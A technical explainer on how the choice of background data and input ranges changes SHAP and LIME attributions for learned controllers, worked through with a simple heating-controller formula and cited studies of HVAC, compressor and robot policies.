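# How background data and input ranges affect SHAP and LIME explanations of a learned controller

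## What SHAP and LIME say about a learned controller

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both feed the model altered versions of an input, record how the output changes, and give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Researchers first used the methods on classifiers, which sort inputs such as emails or photographs into categories, and later applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such programs, including work that uses SHAP and LIME.

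Engineers now apply SHAP and LIME to programs that run equipment or advise the people who do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP on a program that sets the heat pump and floor-heating valves of a house in Madrid. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses it on the air compressors of a tool factory and finds that tank pressure and forecast demand mattered most. *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* (Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains a program that recommends which runways an airport should use. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) applies LIME to a radar controller, and *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling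 Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) mentions that Gjaerum and colleagues had earlier used LIME on a vessel that docks itself.

For the Madrid house, the SHAP analysis ranked indoor temperatures, humidity and the time of day and year highest. It found that the heating set-points, the temperatures the occupants ask for, had almost no influence. Manjavacas and colleagues attribute this to the set-points staying constant throughout the simulation that supplied the data. They also report varying the set-points at random between 19 and 21 °C during training, so the controller may well respond to them, but SHAP cannot show whether it does from data in which the set-points never change.

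### The controller as a function

A learned controller, or policy, is a function from a state to an action. The state is the list of numbers the controller reads at one moment. In the Madrid house, it includes the outdoor temperature, wind, direct sunshine, the temperature and humidity of each zone, the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump, and the hour and month. Every half hour, a neural network turns that list into a valve position for each heating circuit and a water temperature for the heat pump.

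Some policies are deterministic and return one action for each state. Others are stochastic and return a probability for every possible action. The type of policy determines which output SHAP or LIME explains. For a controller that sets a valve opening, that output is the size of the opening. For a controller that chooses from a few possible actions, it is usually the probability of one of them, so *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) has LIME treat the choice of action as a classification task.

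Training often produces more than the policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained a simulated car to keep to speed limits while saving energy. Their algorithm trains an actor network, which maps the state to an acceleration, together with a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor matters for the explanation once training ends, so SHAP and LIME describe how the action depends on the inputs but do not measure whether the action was a good one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives separate explanations for what a controller does, what reward it achieves and what reward it can expect.

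Some controllers carry memory from step to step, so they are functions of the current state only if that memory counts as part of the state. The building controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses memory because its sensors do not capture the full thermal condition of the building, and it has to infer the rest from recent history. Two identical sensor readings can therefore lead to different actions.

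### A heating controller small enough to check by hand

The worked example from here on is a heating controller with two inputs. The input e is the number of degrees by which the room falls short of its set-point, and w is the outdoor temperature in °C. The action u is the heating output as a share of the maximum:

u = clip(0.25e + 0.02(20 − w), 0, 1)

The clip sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Between those limits, each degree the room is below its target adds 0.25 to the output, and each degree the outdoor temperature drops adds 0.02. When it is 0 °C outside, the heating reaches full output once the room is 2.4 degrees below target.

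The state to explain is e = 1, w = 0: the room is one degree too cold and it is freezing outside. The controller then gives u = 0.25 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.65. A short log of its operation holds four states, one of which is the state to explain:

| e (degrees below set-point) | w (outdoor temperature, °C) | u (heating output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.85 |

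This formula is short enough to understand without SHAP or LIME, so we can check every attribution against it. That would be impossible for a network with dozens of inputs. The two inputs in the log are also correlated, as tends to happen in real heating data, because the room is at its set-point in mild weather and below it in cold weather.

### Which states a controller meets

Unlike an image classifier, a controller influences its next input, because its action changes the room, tank or car that it measures. Suppose that at 0 °C outside, the house loses heat exactly as fast as an output of 0.65 supplies it. The example controller then holds the room one degree below the set-point and stays at the state (1, 0) for as long as the weather lasts. A controller that reacts twice as strongly to the indoor shortfall, with 0.5e in place of 0.25e, would reach 0.65 at a shortfall of half a degree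 in the same house and weather (ignoring the slightly larger heat loss of the warmer room). It would settle at (0.5, 0), a state that appears nowhere in the example controller's log.

The same thing happens in industry. When Bezold and colleagues ran their compressor controller on a recorded day of factory demand, it, as intended, kept the tank at a lower average pressure than the installed controller had and saved about 4% of the energy. Pressure records from the installed controller therefore describe a different set of states from those the new one produces.

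Anyone who wants to explain a controller can therefore draw comparison states from several places, and it is easy to take one for another.

**Training states** are those the controller encountered during training. They depend on the simulator or the historical records, and on the poor actions the controller takes before it has learned its task. In the Madrid project they came from 200 simulated heating seasons with randomly disturbed weather. The runway program learned from historical records, in which human air traffic controllers had made the decisions. Ebensperger and colleagues chose a training algorithm meant to handle differences between those decisions and the ones the learned policy would make.

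**Operating states** are those the controller meets when it is in charge and no longer learning. If the policy and its surroundings stay the same, these states have a steady-state distribution, which gives the long-run probability of finding the controller in each state. A change in either the policy or its surroundings can change this distribution. Beechey and colleagues use it to define what a controller would do with only part of its information. For a heating controller, the long run has to include whole years. The Madrid trial lasted thirteen days, or roughly 600 decisions, which is a small and mild sample.

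**The declared range** gives the lower and upper limits between which engineers state that each input is valid. They set these limits from data sheets, safety rules or judgement, and the limits don't show how often any value occurs. Because each input has its own limits, the declared range for two inputs is a rectangle, and the controller may never encounter the combinations in some of its corners. In a small example from Liessner and colleagues, a car can detect upcoming speed limits up to 150 metres ahead, and one of its inputs is the distance to the second of them. On the test route they analyse, this input is always 150.

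None of these sets has to contain another. Training usually includes states that a competent controller avoids, and operation can include states that training lacked. In the Madrid house, outdoor humidity and sunshine differed substantially from the weather file used in the simulation. Indoor humidity also jumped whenever someone showered and left the bathroom door open, which the simulation had not allowed for. Manjavacas and colleagues revised the simulation to narrow these gaps, but the dates still differed. Their set-up dates each simulated season from 15 November to 15 March, though one chart of results shows 1 November to 31 March. The real trial ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026, so its April days fell outside the simulated season on either dating, and the month is one of the controller's inputs. The controller still kept the rooms close to their comfort limits, so a state outside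 the training set need not produce a bad action, but this doesn't show that an explanation of the action is sound.

In a check separate from their SHAP analysis, Bezold and colleagues deliberately tested their controller beyond normal operation to see whether its response stayed physically sensible. They fed it tank pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, although the plant's upper limit is 8 bar, and demand forecasts up to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. Inputs from outside the training data are useful for such a test, but it is much less clear that they are a good reference for explaining an ordinary decision.

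### Attributions and the Shapley formula

An attribution is the number that an explanation method assigns to one input for one action. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes a family of methods in which a base value plus one attribution for each input equals the action or approximates it. Positive attributions raise the total and negative ones lower it.

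SHAP takes its attributions from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it, when each player's usefulness depends on who else takes part. Here the inputs are the players and the action is what they earn. Write v(C) for the action when the controller knows only the inputs in the set C, and n for the number of inputs. The attribution of input i is

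φᵢ = Σ ( |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(C with i added) − v(C) )

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves i out, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The bracket on the right is the change in the action when input i becomes known. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The attribution is therefore an average: reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the action moves when i appears, and average over every order.

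With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula for the heating controller shrinks to

φ(e) = ½ (v(e) − v(none)) + ½ (v(e, w) − v(w))

φ(w) = ½ (v(w) − v(none)) + ½ (v(e, w) − v(e))

Added together, the two lines give v(e, w) − v(none), the full distance from the action with nothing known to the actual action.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

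- Efficiency: the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the action with every input known and the action with none known.
- Linearity: if a controller's action is a weighted sum of two other controllers' actions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two inputs receive equal attributions if they change the action equally, whichever other inputs are already known.
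- Nullity: an input that never changes the action, whichever other inputs are known, receives zero.

The last condition rules out splitting the total equally among all inputs, which would satisfy the other three conditions but give credit to a sensor that the controller ignores.

The axioms determine how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but not how to choose v, and that choice can determine the attributions. Beechey and colleagues show this with a car that reads a road sign giving the direction and distance to its destination. Two versions of the car always turn right when the whole sign is visible. Car A turns right if it can see the direction and otherwise picks a side at random. Car B turns right if it can see either item and picks at random only when it sees neither. For car A, the direction receives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the distance receives 0. For car B, each item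 receives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The cars behave identically when the sign is fully visible, so the attributions differ only because of what each car does when information is missing.

### Why both methods need other inputs

LIME, proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates many altered versions of the input being explained and runs the model on each. It gives each result a weight that shrinks with the altered input's distance from the original. It then fits a linear model, the equivalent of a straight line when there are several inputs, to the weighted results and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The linear model has to match the controller only near the state being explained, and the weights determine how large that neighbourhood is.

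Neither method can work from the explained state alone. Running the heating controller once gives 0.65 but doesn't show how to divide that output between the inputs. The formula doesn't determine the division either. As written, it seems to credit 0.25 to the cold room and 0.40 to the weather. Between the limits, the same function can be written as 0.25(e + 1.6) − 0.02w, which seems to credit all 0.65 to the room and nothing to the weather. The first version treats an outdoor temperature of 20 °C as neutral, while the second treats 0 °C as neutral. Any division of credit therefore depends on a point of comparison that somebody has to supply.

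We cannot remove an input to see how the controller responds, because a neural network multiplies every input by learned weights and so needs a number in each slot. A zero would count as a real reading, meaning freezing weather for w and a room exactly at its set-point for e. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. In the Shapley formula, the trained controller supplies v only for the complete set of inputs, and every other value of v has to come from an assumption.

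One could train a separate controller for every subset of inputs. The car controller of Liessner and colleagues has seven inputs, which gives 128 subsets. Beechey and colleagues object that controllers trained on partial information may never settle on a policy, or may behave nothing like the controller being explained. They also consider teaching the controller a special value for "unknown", but this requires changing its training, so it can't be applied to a controller already in use.

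SHAP and LIME keep some of the controller's inputs, replace the others with different numbers, and run the controller unchanged. SHAP takes the replacements from a background dataset of other states and averages the resulting actions, while LIME draws its altered inputs at random around the state being explained. Both methods therefore give the controller inputs that it did not face at that moment and may never have faced. Liessner and colleagues warned that random values might form combinations the controller was not trained on, where its output cannot be assumed valid, so they used states recorded on a new test drive for their own analysis.

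## How SHAP uses the background dataset

Lundberg and Lee proposed several ways to calculate SHAP attributions from a background dataset. Of these, KernelSHAP works with any controller because it only has to run the controller and doesn't need access to its weights.

### KernelSHAP step by step

Suppose the controller reads M inputs and the background dataset holds N states. To explain the action in one state, KernelSHAP goes through five steps:

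1. Choose a subset of the inputs to keep. The other inputs count as absent.
2. Copy the background dataset and, in each of its N rows, overwrite the kept inputs with their values from the state being explained. The absent inputs retain their background values, so every row becomes a mixed input.
3. Run the controller on the N mixed inputs and average the actions. This average serves as v(C) for that subset.
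4. Repeat the first three steps for other subsets.
5. Fit the linear model g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M to the averages, where zᵢ is 1 if the subset keeps input i and 0 if it doesn't. The fitted coefficients φ₁ to φ_M are the attributions.

ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page of an R package, describes this replacement of whole columns. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly different step, which fills the absent inputs with random draws from the background. Both methods choose the replacements without regard to the kept values, so this is marginal SHAP, and some of the mixed inputs may be physically impossible.

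The heating controller has two inputs and therefore four subsets. With the four logged states as background and e = 1, w = 0 as the state to explain, the first three steps give:

| Inputs kept | Mixed inputs (e, w) | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 20), (0, 10), (1, 0), (1, −10) | 0, 0.20, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.425 |
| e | (1, 20), (1, 10), (1, 0), (1, −10) | 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.55 |
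| w | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.40, 0.40, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.525 |
| both | (1, 0) four times | 0.65 each time | 0.65 |

The fit in the last step does not treat all subsets alike. A subset that keeps k of the M inputs has the weight

weight = (M − 1) / ( (M choose k) × k × (M − k) )

where "M choose k" is the number of different subsets of that size. For a controller with seven inputs, such as the simulated car of Liessner and colleagues, a subset that keeps one input or six has a weight of 1/7. A subset that keeps three or four has a weight of 1/70. The subsets near the two ends count for most because they show what an input does almost alone, or what its absence does when nearly everything else is known.

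For the empty subset and the complete set, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The fitted line therefore has to match those two averages exactly, while it only has to come close to the others.

Two inputs are enough to see why this regression returns Shapley values. Write A for v(e) − v(none), B for v(w) − v(none) and T for v(e, w) − v(none). The two subsets that keep one input have equal weight, so the fit minimises (A − φ(e))² + (B − φ(w))², where φ(e) and φ(w) must sum to T. The least-squares solution splits the leftover T − A − B equally between the inputs, which gives φ(e) = ½A + ½(T − B). Since T − B equals v(e, w) − v(w), this is the Shapley formula for two inputs. With the averages in the table, φ(e) = ½(0.55 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.525) = 0.125 and φ(w) = ½(0.525 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.55) = 0.10.

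Larger controllers have too many subsets of inputs to try them all. The simulated four-legged robot that Engelhardt and colleagues explain has 27 inputs, so it has about 134 million subsets. According to the documentation of the SHAP library, the standard software for the method, its explanation function defaults to 2M + 2,048 evaluations per explained action, where M is the number of inputs, or 2,102 for this robot. Since version 0.47.0, the function also selects ten inputs by default for the final fit and gives the others an attribution of zero. A zero for a controller with more than ten inputs may therefore come from this setting, which the engineer can change.

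### The base value and the contrast

Because the fit has to match the empty subset, φ₀ equals the average action over the background dataset. This is the base value. Because the fit also has to match the complete set, the base value and the attributions add up to the action:

action = base value + φ₁ + … + φ_M

For the heating controller, the base value plus the two attributions equals the action: 0.425 + 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.65. The attributions divide only the difference of 0.225 between the action and the base value. They therefore explain why the action differs from the average action over the background states, and using a different set of states changes the comparison.

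The average action may be one that the controller never takes. In this example, none of the four logged states produces an output of 0.425. When a controller has several outputs, such as a torque for each joint of a robot, each output has its own base value and attributions. For a controller that returns the probability p of an action, the library can also compute attributions in log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)). The attributions then add up to a difference in log-odds instead of a difference in probability.

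### The linear case

For a linear controller, we can write down the attributions without running KernelSHAP. Let the action be b + a₁x₁ + … + a_M x_M, and let mᵢ be the mean of input i over the background dataset. In the average for any subset, each kept input contributes aᵢxᵢ and each absent input contributes aᵢmᵢ. Moving input i from absent to kept therefore changes the average by aᵢxᵢ − aᵢmᵢ, whichever other inputs the subset holds. The Shapley formula averages this change over all orders, and the average of a constant is the constant itself:

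φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee give this result with a base value of b, the constant term, which is correct only if the inputs' mean contributions sum to zero. In general, the base value is b + a₁m₁ + … + a_M m_M. Between its limits, the heating controller is u = 0.40 + 0.25e − 0.02w, and the four logged states have means of 0.5 for e and 5 for w, so the base value is 0.40 + 0.125 − 0.10 = 0.425. Adding the attributions to b = 0.40 instead would give 0.625, which is 0.025 below the controller's action.

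The formula gives attributions of 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 for the indoor shortfall and −0.02 × (0 − 5) = 0.10 for the outdoor temperature. It applies here because none of the mixed inputs in the table pushes the output below 0 or above 1. When some do, the controller is not linear over the background, and we need the full calculation.

With a single background state, the mean is that state. If it is e = 0, w = 10, when the room was at its set-point on a mild day, the base value is 0.20. The attributions are 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25 for the shortfall and −0.02 × (0 − 10) = 0.20 for the outdoor temperature. Both are twice as large as with the four logged states, although the controller, the state being explained and the action are the same.

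Each attribution is the coefficient aᵢ multiplied by the distance xᵢ − mᵢ. The coefficient describes the controller and does not depend on the background, while the distance describes how unusual the state is compared with the background. A small attribution can therefore mean that the controller barely responds to an input, or that the input is near its usual value.

The second explanation applies to the constant set-points in the Madrid house. If an input has the same value in the explained state and throughout the background, replacing it with a background value doesn't change the controller's output, so its attribution is zero for any controller, linear or not.

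### One baseline state or a whole distribution

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a result that connects the two kinds of background. For marginal SHAP, the attributions relative to a whole dataset are the average of the attributions relative to each of its states taken singly. We can check this on the heating log:

| Background state (e, w) | Base value | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
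|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 20) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| (0, 10) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −10) | 0.85 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The attributions differ widely between rows. Relative to the warmest state, the weather has a larger attribution than the room. In the next row, the room has the larger one. Relative to the coldest state, the weather's attribution is negative, because 0 °C requires less heating than −10 °C. The weather's average attribution of 0.10 is correct, but it hides the fact that the weather raises the output relative to some states and lowers it relative to others.

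Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 because large positive and negative values cancelled out. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of all five inputs in more than 60% of the comparisons with single states. They recommend looking at the spread of the separate attributions before relying on the mean, and they also sort the background into groups that give similar attributions.

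Grouping also helps with the heating log. With the two mild states as the background, the base value is 0.10, and SHAP attributes 0.25 to the shortfall and 0.30 to the weather. With the two cold states, the base value is 0.75, and SHAP attributes nothing to the shortfall and −0.10 to the weather. An operator can make sense of both explanations. The output is higher than on mild days because the room and the weather are both colder, and it is lower than is typical of cold days because the weather is less severe.

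A single baseline state avoids the cancelling and needs only one run of the controller for each subset. It also makes the comparison easy to interpret, for example as "compared with yesterday at noon". However, the explanation then depends entirely on that one state, so any sensor fault or passing disturbance in it can distort the result.

The background can be replaced by its mean, a single state that summarises many. In the linear heating example, the mean state (0.5, 5) gives an action of 0.425 and exactly the same attributions as the full log. Lundberg and Lee list this shortcut as an approximation that assumes the model is linear, and clipping the output is enough to make it inaccurate. Suppose the background consists of a hot day (0, 30) and a mild day (0, 10). The heating output is 0 on the hot day, where the clip applies, and 0.20 on the mild day, so the base value is 0.10 and the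 attributions are 0.20 for the shortfall and 0.35 for the weather. Using the mean of the two days, (0, 20), gives a base value of 0 and attributions of 0.25 and 0.40.

Using a distribution also introduces sampling error when the background is only a sample of the states that interest the engineer. The overall attribution is a mean, so Merrick and Taly give it a 95% confidence interval, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the separate attributions divided by the square root of their number. With 100 background states, the hour of the day in the bicycle model received an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. The interval measures only sampling error, so a narrow one doesn't show that the sampled states were the right ones to compare with.

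### The reference as part of the question

Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the background deliberately. They draw on findings in cognitive psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they argue, the useful comparison is with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

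They apply this to a model that scores the risk of a borrower defaulting on a loan. The model rejected an applicant with a high income and a score of 0.28. Relative to all applications, recently opened accounts received 0.10, while income, credit score and the ratio of debt to income each received 0.00. Relative to accepted applications only, recently opened accounts still had the highest value, 0.11, but income and credit score rose to 0.02 each and the debt ratio to 0.03. The first set of values therefore doesn't show how those three inputs separate this applicant from the people who got a loan.

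The right background data for a controller likewise depends on the question. If an operator asks why the heating is at 65% when it was at 20% yesterday, the background is yesterday's state. Explaining why the heating is working harder than usual this winter requires a season of records.

The objection to this view is that an explanation of a controller should depend on the controller, not on who requests it. Two engineers using the same software to explain the same logged action can get different attributions if they choose different backgrounds, and one of them may have a reason to prefer a particular result. For the heating controller, choosing (0, 0) as the background state makes the outdoor temperature's attribution zero, because the outdoor temperature is 0 °C in both that state and the state being explained. The Shapley axioms don't prevent this, because they take the value function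 v as given.

A hiring example from Merrick and Taly strengthens the objection. A model for a removals company recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The rule treats the two inputs identically, and both are true of this applicant. With an applicant pool that is 90% male and 50% good lifters, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. The 0.05 would badly mislead anyone checking the model for discrimination. The values are accurate as a comparison with the pool, since nearly all the other applicants are also male and lifting is what sets this one apart. If the comparison is instead with a woman who is not a good lifter, each input receives 0.5.

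Some designers of attribution methods have tried to answer this objection by using a reference that carries no information, such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. It is hard to say what that would be for a controller. One candidate is a state in which the controller does nothing, but more than one state qualifies, and they can divide the credit differently. The heating output is 0 when the room is at its set-point and it is 20 °C outside, and this reference gives 0.25 to the room and 0.40 to the weather. The output is also 0 when it is freezing outside and the room is 1.6 degrees too warm, and this reference gives all 0.65 to the room. These are the same two divisions that came from writing the controller's formula in two ways.

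The objection therefore applies to attributions published without their background dataset and to backgrounds chosen after seeing the results. It doesn't provide an alternative that needs no reference. A linear controller's coefficients describe what it responds to in general better than SHAP values do, because they don't change with the background. For a neural network, an engineer can vary one input at a time and record the action, though the result will depend on the values at which the other inputs are held.

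### When an attribution jumps because the action jumps

The base value stays fixed while a controller runs, so when the action changes, the attributions must change too. Engelhardt and colleagues show how easily this can lead someone to misread the attributions. They plot the attributions for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, over about 70 time steps, or roughly two strokes. The robot has eight inputs and two motors (rotors), and each motor has its own set of attributions.

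For the first motor, the speed of the robot's front tip in one direction stands out. Its attribution is large and positive at first, drops steeply around step 10 to become large and negative, and climbs again around step 25. Engelhardt and colleagues interpret this as showing that the tip speed consistently makes a large contribution to the first motor's action, with the same sign as the action. They say it is wrong to read the jumps as sudden changes in the input's role. The action itself jumps at those steps, and since the attributions must add up to the action minus the base value, an input that contributes much of the action will show a similar jump.

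Suppose the sun warms the heating controller's room from one degree below its set-point to the set-point, while the outside temperature stays at 0 °C and the background is still the four logged states. The output falls from 0.65 to 0.40. The attribution of the shortfall falls from 0.125 to −0.125, and the attribution of the weather stays at 0.10. The controller adds 0.25 for each degree of shortfall throughout, so its response to the room hasn't changed. When the room is half a degree too cold, the shortfall's attribution is zero because the shortfall equals its background mean.

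However, requiring the attributions to add up fixes only their total. In a neural network, an attribution can also jump because the controller has become more sensitive to that input in the new state, or because another input has changed that input's effect. Engelhardt and colleagues plot the action above the attributions, which shows when the two jump together. To find out whether the sensitivity also changed, an engineer would have to make a small change to the input before and after the jump and compare how far the action moves each time.

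### Default background sizes

In the SHAP library, a component called a masker replaces absent inputs in tables of numbers. According to its documentation, the standard masker uses at most 100 background states by default and takes a random sample if it receives more. The documentation describes "about 1, 10, 100, or 1000" states as reasonable choices. A second masker for tables, which groups related inputs, has the same default limit. An engineer who supplies a year of heating records to either masker and keeps the default limit therefore gets attributions relative to 100 moments of that year.

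The SHAP function that takes the sample also uses a fixed random seed by default. Repeating the analysis on the same records draws the same 100 states, so identical results on a second run don't show how much a different sample would change them. SHAP has logged a message when it samples the background since version 0.52.0, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The change list for the 0.53.0 release candidate includes no change to the limits.

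The library's original KernelSHAP function has no default background, so the user has to supply one. Its documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and a single reference state or a clustered summary for larger ones. When the background is large, the function prints a warning about slow run times and suggests a summary. InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* shows this warning for a background of 455 rows.

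By default, the R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows and computes exact values for up to eight inputs. According to ModelOriented's change log, the package draws those rows from the states being explained if the user supplies no background and asks for explanations of at least 50 states. If a user submits only January's heating decisions, the package then compares each decision with the rest of January, when cold weather is normal and therefore receives little credit.

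## Which recorded states to use as background, and how many

When an engineer builds a background from recorded states, the choice of log determines what SHAP compares the action with. The number of states affects only how precisely SHAP makes that comparison, so using more states doesn't correct for an unsuitable log.

### What each source compares the action with

Recorded states usually come from runs of the final controller, its training, runs of a different controller, or a single phase of operation. The heating controller example illustrates how much this choice matters. The state to explain is again a room one degree too cold with 0 °C outside, for which the controller outputs 0.65.

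The controller's own runs come from the four-state log. The other controller, which reacts twice as strongly to the indoor shortfall, would have logged shortfalls of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 degrees in the same house and weather. For the training data, suppose we add to the original log two states from early training, when the controller let the room fall two degrees short, once at 10 °C outside and once at 0 °C. The single phase consists of the two cold days.

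| Background | Question it answers | Base value | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own runs | Why does the action differ from what this controller usually does? | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Another controller's runs | Why does it differ from what this controller would do in the situations the other one produced? | 0.3625 | 0.1875 | 0.10 |
| Training data | Why does it differ from what this controller would do across everything it met while learning? | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 |
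| The two cold days | Why does it differ from what this controller does in cold weather? | 0.75 | 0 | −0.10 |

The controller's own runs suit the question operators ask most often, and they also provide a way to check the background. Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's contribution to the probability of an action averages to zero over the states the policy visits in the long run. Their v averages over states that share the kept values, but the result also holds for marginal SHAP when the explained states and the background have the same distribution. In the heating log, the shortfall receives −0.125 on each mild day and 0.125 on each cold day, which averages to zero over the four days. If the background also includes the two training states, the average over the same days is about −0.12. An average well away from zero over a long stretch of operation is a sign that the background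 doesn't match the states the controller now meets.

The drawback of on-policy data is that good control reduces the variation in the input being controlled. A controller that held the room exactly at its set-point in all weathers would always log a shortfall of zero, so the shortfall would get no credit, just as the constant set-points in the Madrid house get none.

Before a new controller goes into service, another controller's records may be the only ones available. The base value is then the new controller's average output over states recorded under the other controller, which may differ from the average that either controller produces in operation. In the example, both controllers logged an average output of 0.425, because the house needed the same heat from either. The base value is only 0.3625, because the new controller reacts less strongly than the other one to the small shortfalls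 in the other's records. The weather's attribution stays at 0.10, since both logs cover the same days, but the room's attribution is 50% larger than with the new controller's own records.

When training data is the background, earlier policies affect the explanation only through the states they reached, because SHAP runs the final controller on each state and doesn't use the recorded actions. But adding two states from early training is enough to reduce the shortfall's attribution to zero, because the one-degree shortfall being explained then equals the background average.

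With the cold days as background, the shortfall gets zero attribution because the room was one degree short on both days, as it is now. Taking the background from a single phase often narrows the range of the inputs that define that phase, which reduces their attribution.

### Reweighting the training data

Running the final controller again to collect new states can be expensive or disturb the plant. Many training programs already keep a replay buffer of past states and actions, but it mixes exploration with the choices of many earlier policies. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) tested whether weighting the stored states can make up for this mixture.

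FastSVERL trains a second neural network to estimate v(C) for any state and any set of known inputs. The states used to train this network serve as a background dataset. The test used a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the controller has two guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. This version has 8 inputs and 53 states, few enough to calculate v exactly.

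Beechey and Şimşek trained the network in three ways: on states from the final policy, on the unweighted replay buffer, and on the weighted replay buffer. They repeated each version 20 times and measured the mean squared difference from the exact values. Weighting the buffer lowered the error, but training on states from the final policy gave the lowest error.

Ideally, each stored state would have the weight

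p(s) / b(s)

where p(s) is how often the final policy visits state s and b(s) is how often s occurs in the buffer. A state that the final policy visits twice as often as the buffer suggests would then count double. Neither frequency is known, so Beechey and Şimşek replace the ratio with one that they can calculate:

weight = π(s, a) / πₜ(s, a)

Here a is the action recorded in state s, π(s, a) is the probability that the final policy would take it, and πₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy in use at the time would have taken it. If an early policy turned the heating on with probability 0.2 and the final policy would turn it on with probability 0.8, a record of the heating coming on has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a record of it staying off has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

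According to Beechey and Şimşek, the correction works poorly in two cases. If the buffer contains few of the states that the final policy visits, reweighting cannot add them. If the old and new policies differ greatly, a few records receive very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Beechey and Şimşek expect both problems to be smaller with data from late in training.

The substitution itself also has a weakness. The first ratio compares how often the policies reach a state, whereas the second compares their actions within that state. In the heating example, the early policy produces a weight of 4 in 20% of cases and 0.25 in 80%, which averages to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. The average is 1 for any two policies, provided the old one sometimes takes every action that the new one might take. With plenty of data, the weights therefore leave each state's share of the buffer roughly unchanged.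 Correcting the shares properly would mean multiplying the ratios for all the earlier actions that led to the state, and such products vary enormously. The improvement in Mastermind may be partly due to the limited size of the buffer, or to early policies that almost never took the final policy's actions.

How the weights are applied can also reverse their effect. In a second test, on a grid with seven states, raw weights gave a larger error than no weights. Dividing the weights in each training batch by their sum solved this and gave the best result of the versions that used the buffer. Limiting the weights to a range around 1, a common way to steady such estimates, increased the error.

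The formula also needs a policy that assigns probabilities to actions. The heating controller returns a single output for each state, so the ratio has no useful value. For a controller like this, it is simpler to switch off learning and exploration, run the controller in the simulator used for training, and record the states it reaches. If that is impossible, using the most recent part of the buffer is better than using all of it.

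### How the error falls as the background grows

Engelhardt and colleagues measured how many states SHAP needs once the log has been chosen. They trained controllers for a simulated lunar lander, which fires its engines to touch down, and for five simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. They then ran each controller for ten episodes (complete attempts at the task), which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot.

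They made backgrounds of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 states from each of these pools, once by random sampling and once by k-means clustering, which sorts the states into groups and represents each group by its average. They calculated attributions with every background for the same 1,000 states from other episodes, and repeated each run five times. The error is the root mean squared difference from the attributions with 1,000 background states, divided by the standard deviation of the action. An error of 0.10 means that attributions are typically off by a tenth of the action's usual variation.

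The errors fell along nearly straight lines on graphs with logarithmic axes, so Engelhardt and colleagues fitted a power law to each. In the table, N is the number of background states, and the last column gives the errors calculated from the fitted laws for N = 10.

| Task | Inputs | Error with sampling | Error with clustering | Errors at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.53 × N^−0.53 | 0.54 × N^−0.83 | 0.16 and 0.08 |
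| Swimmer | 8 | 0.38 × N^−0.60 | 0.23 × N^−0.97 | 0.10 and 0.02 |
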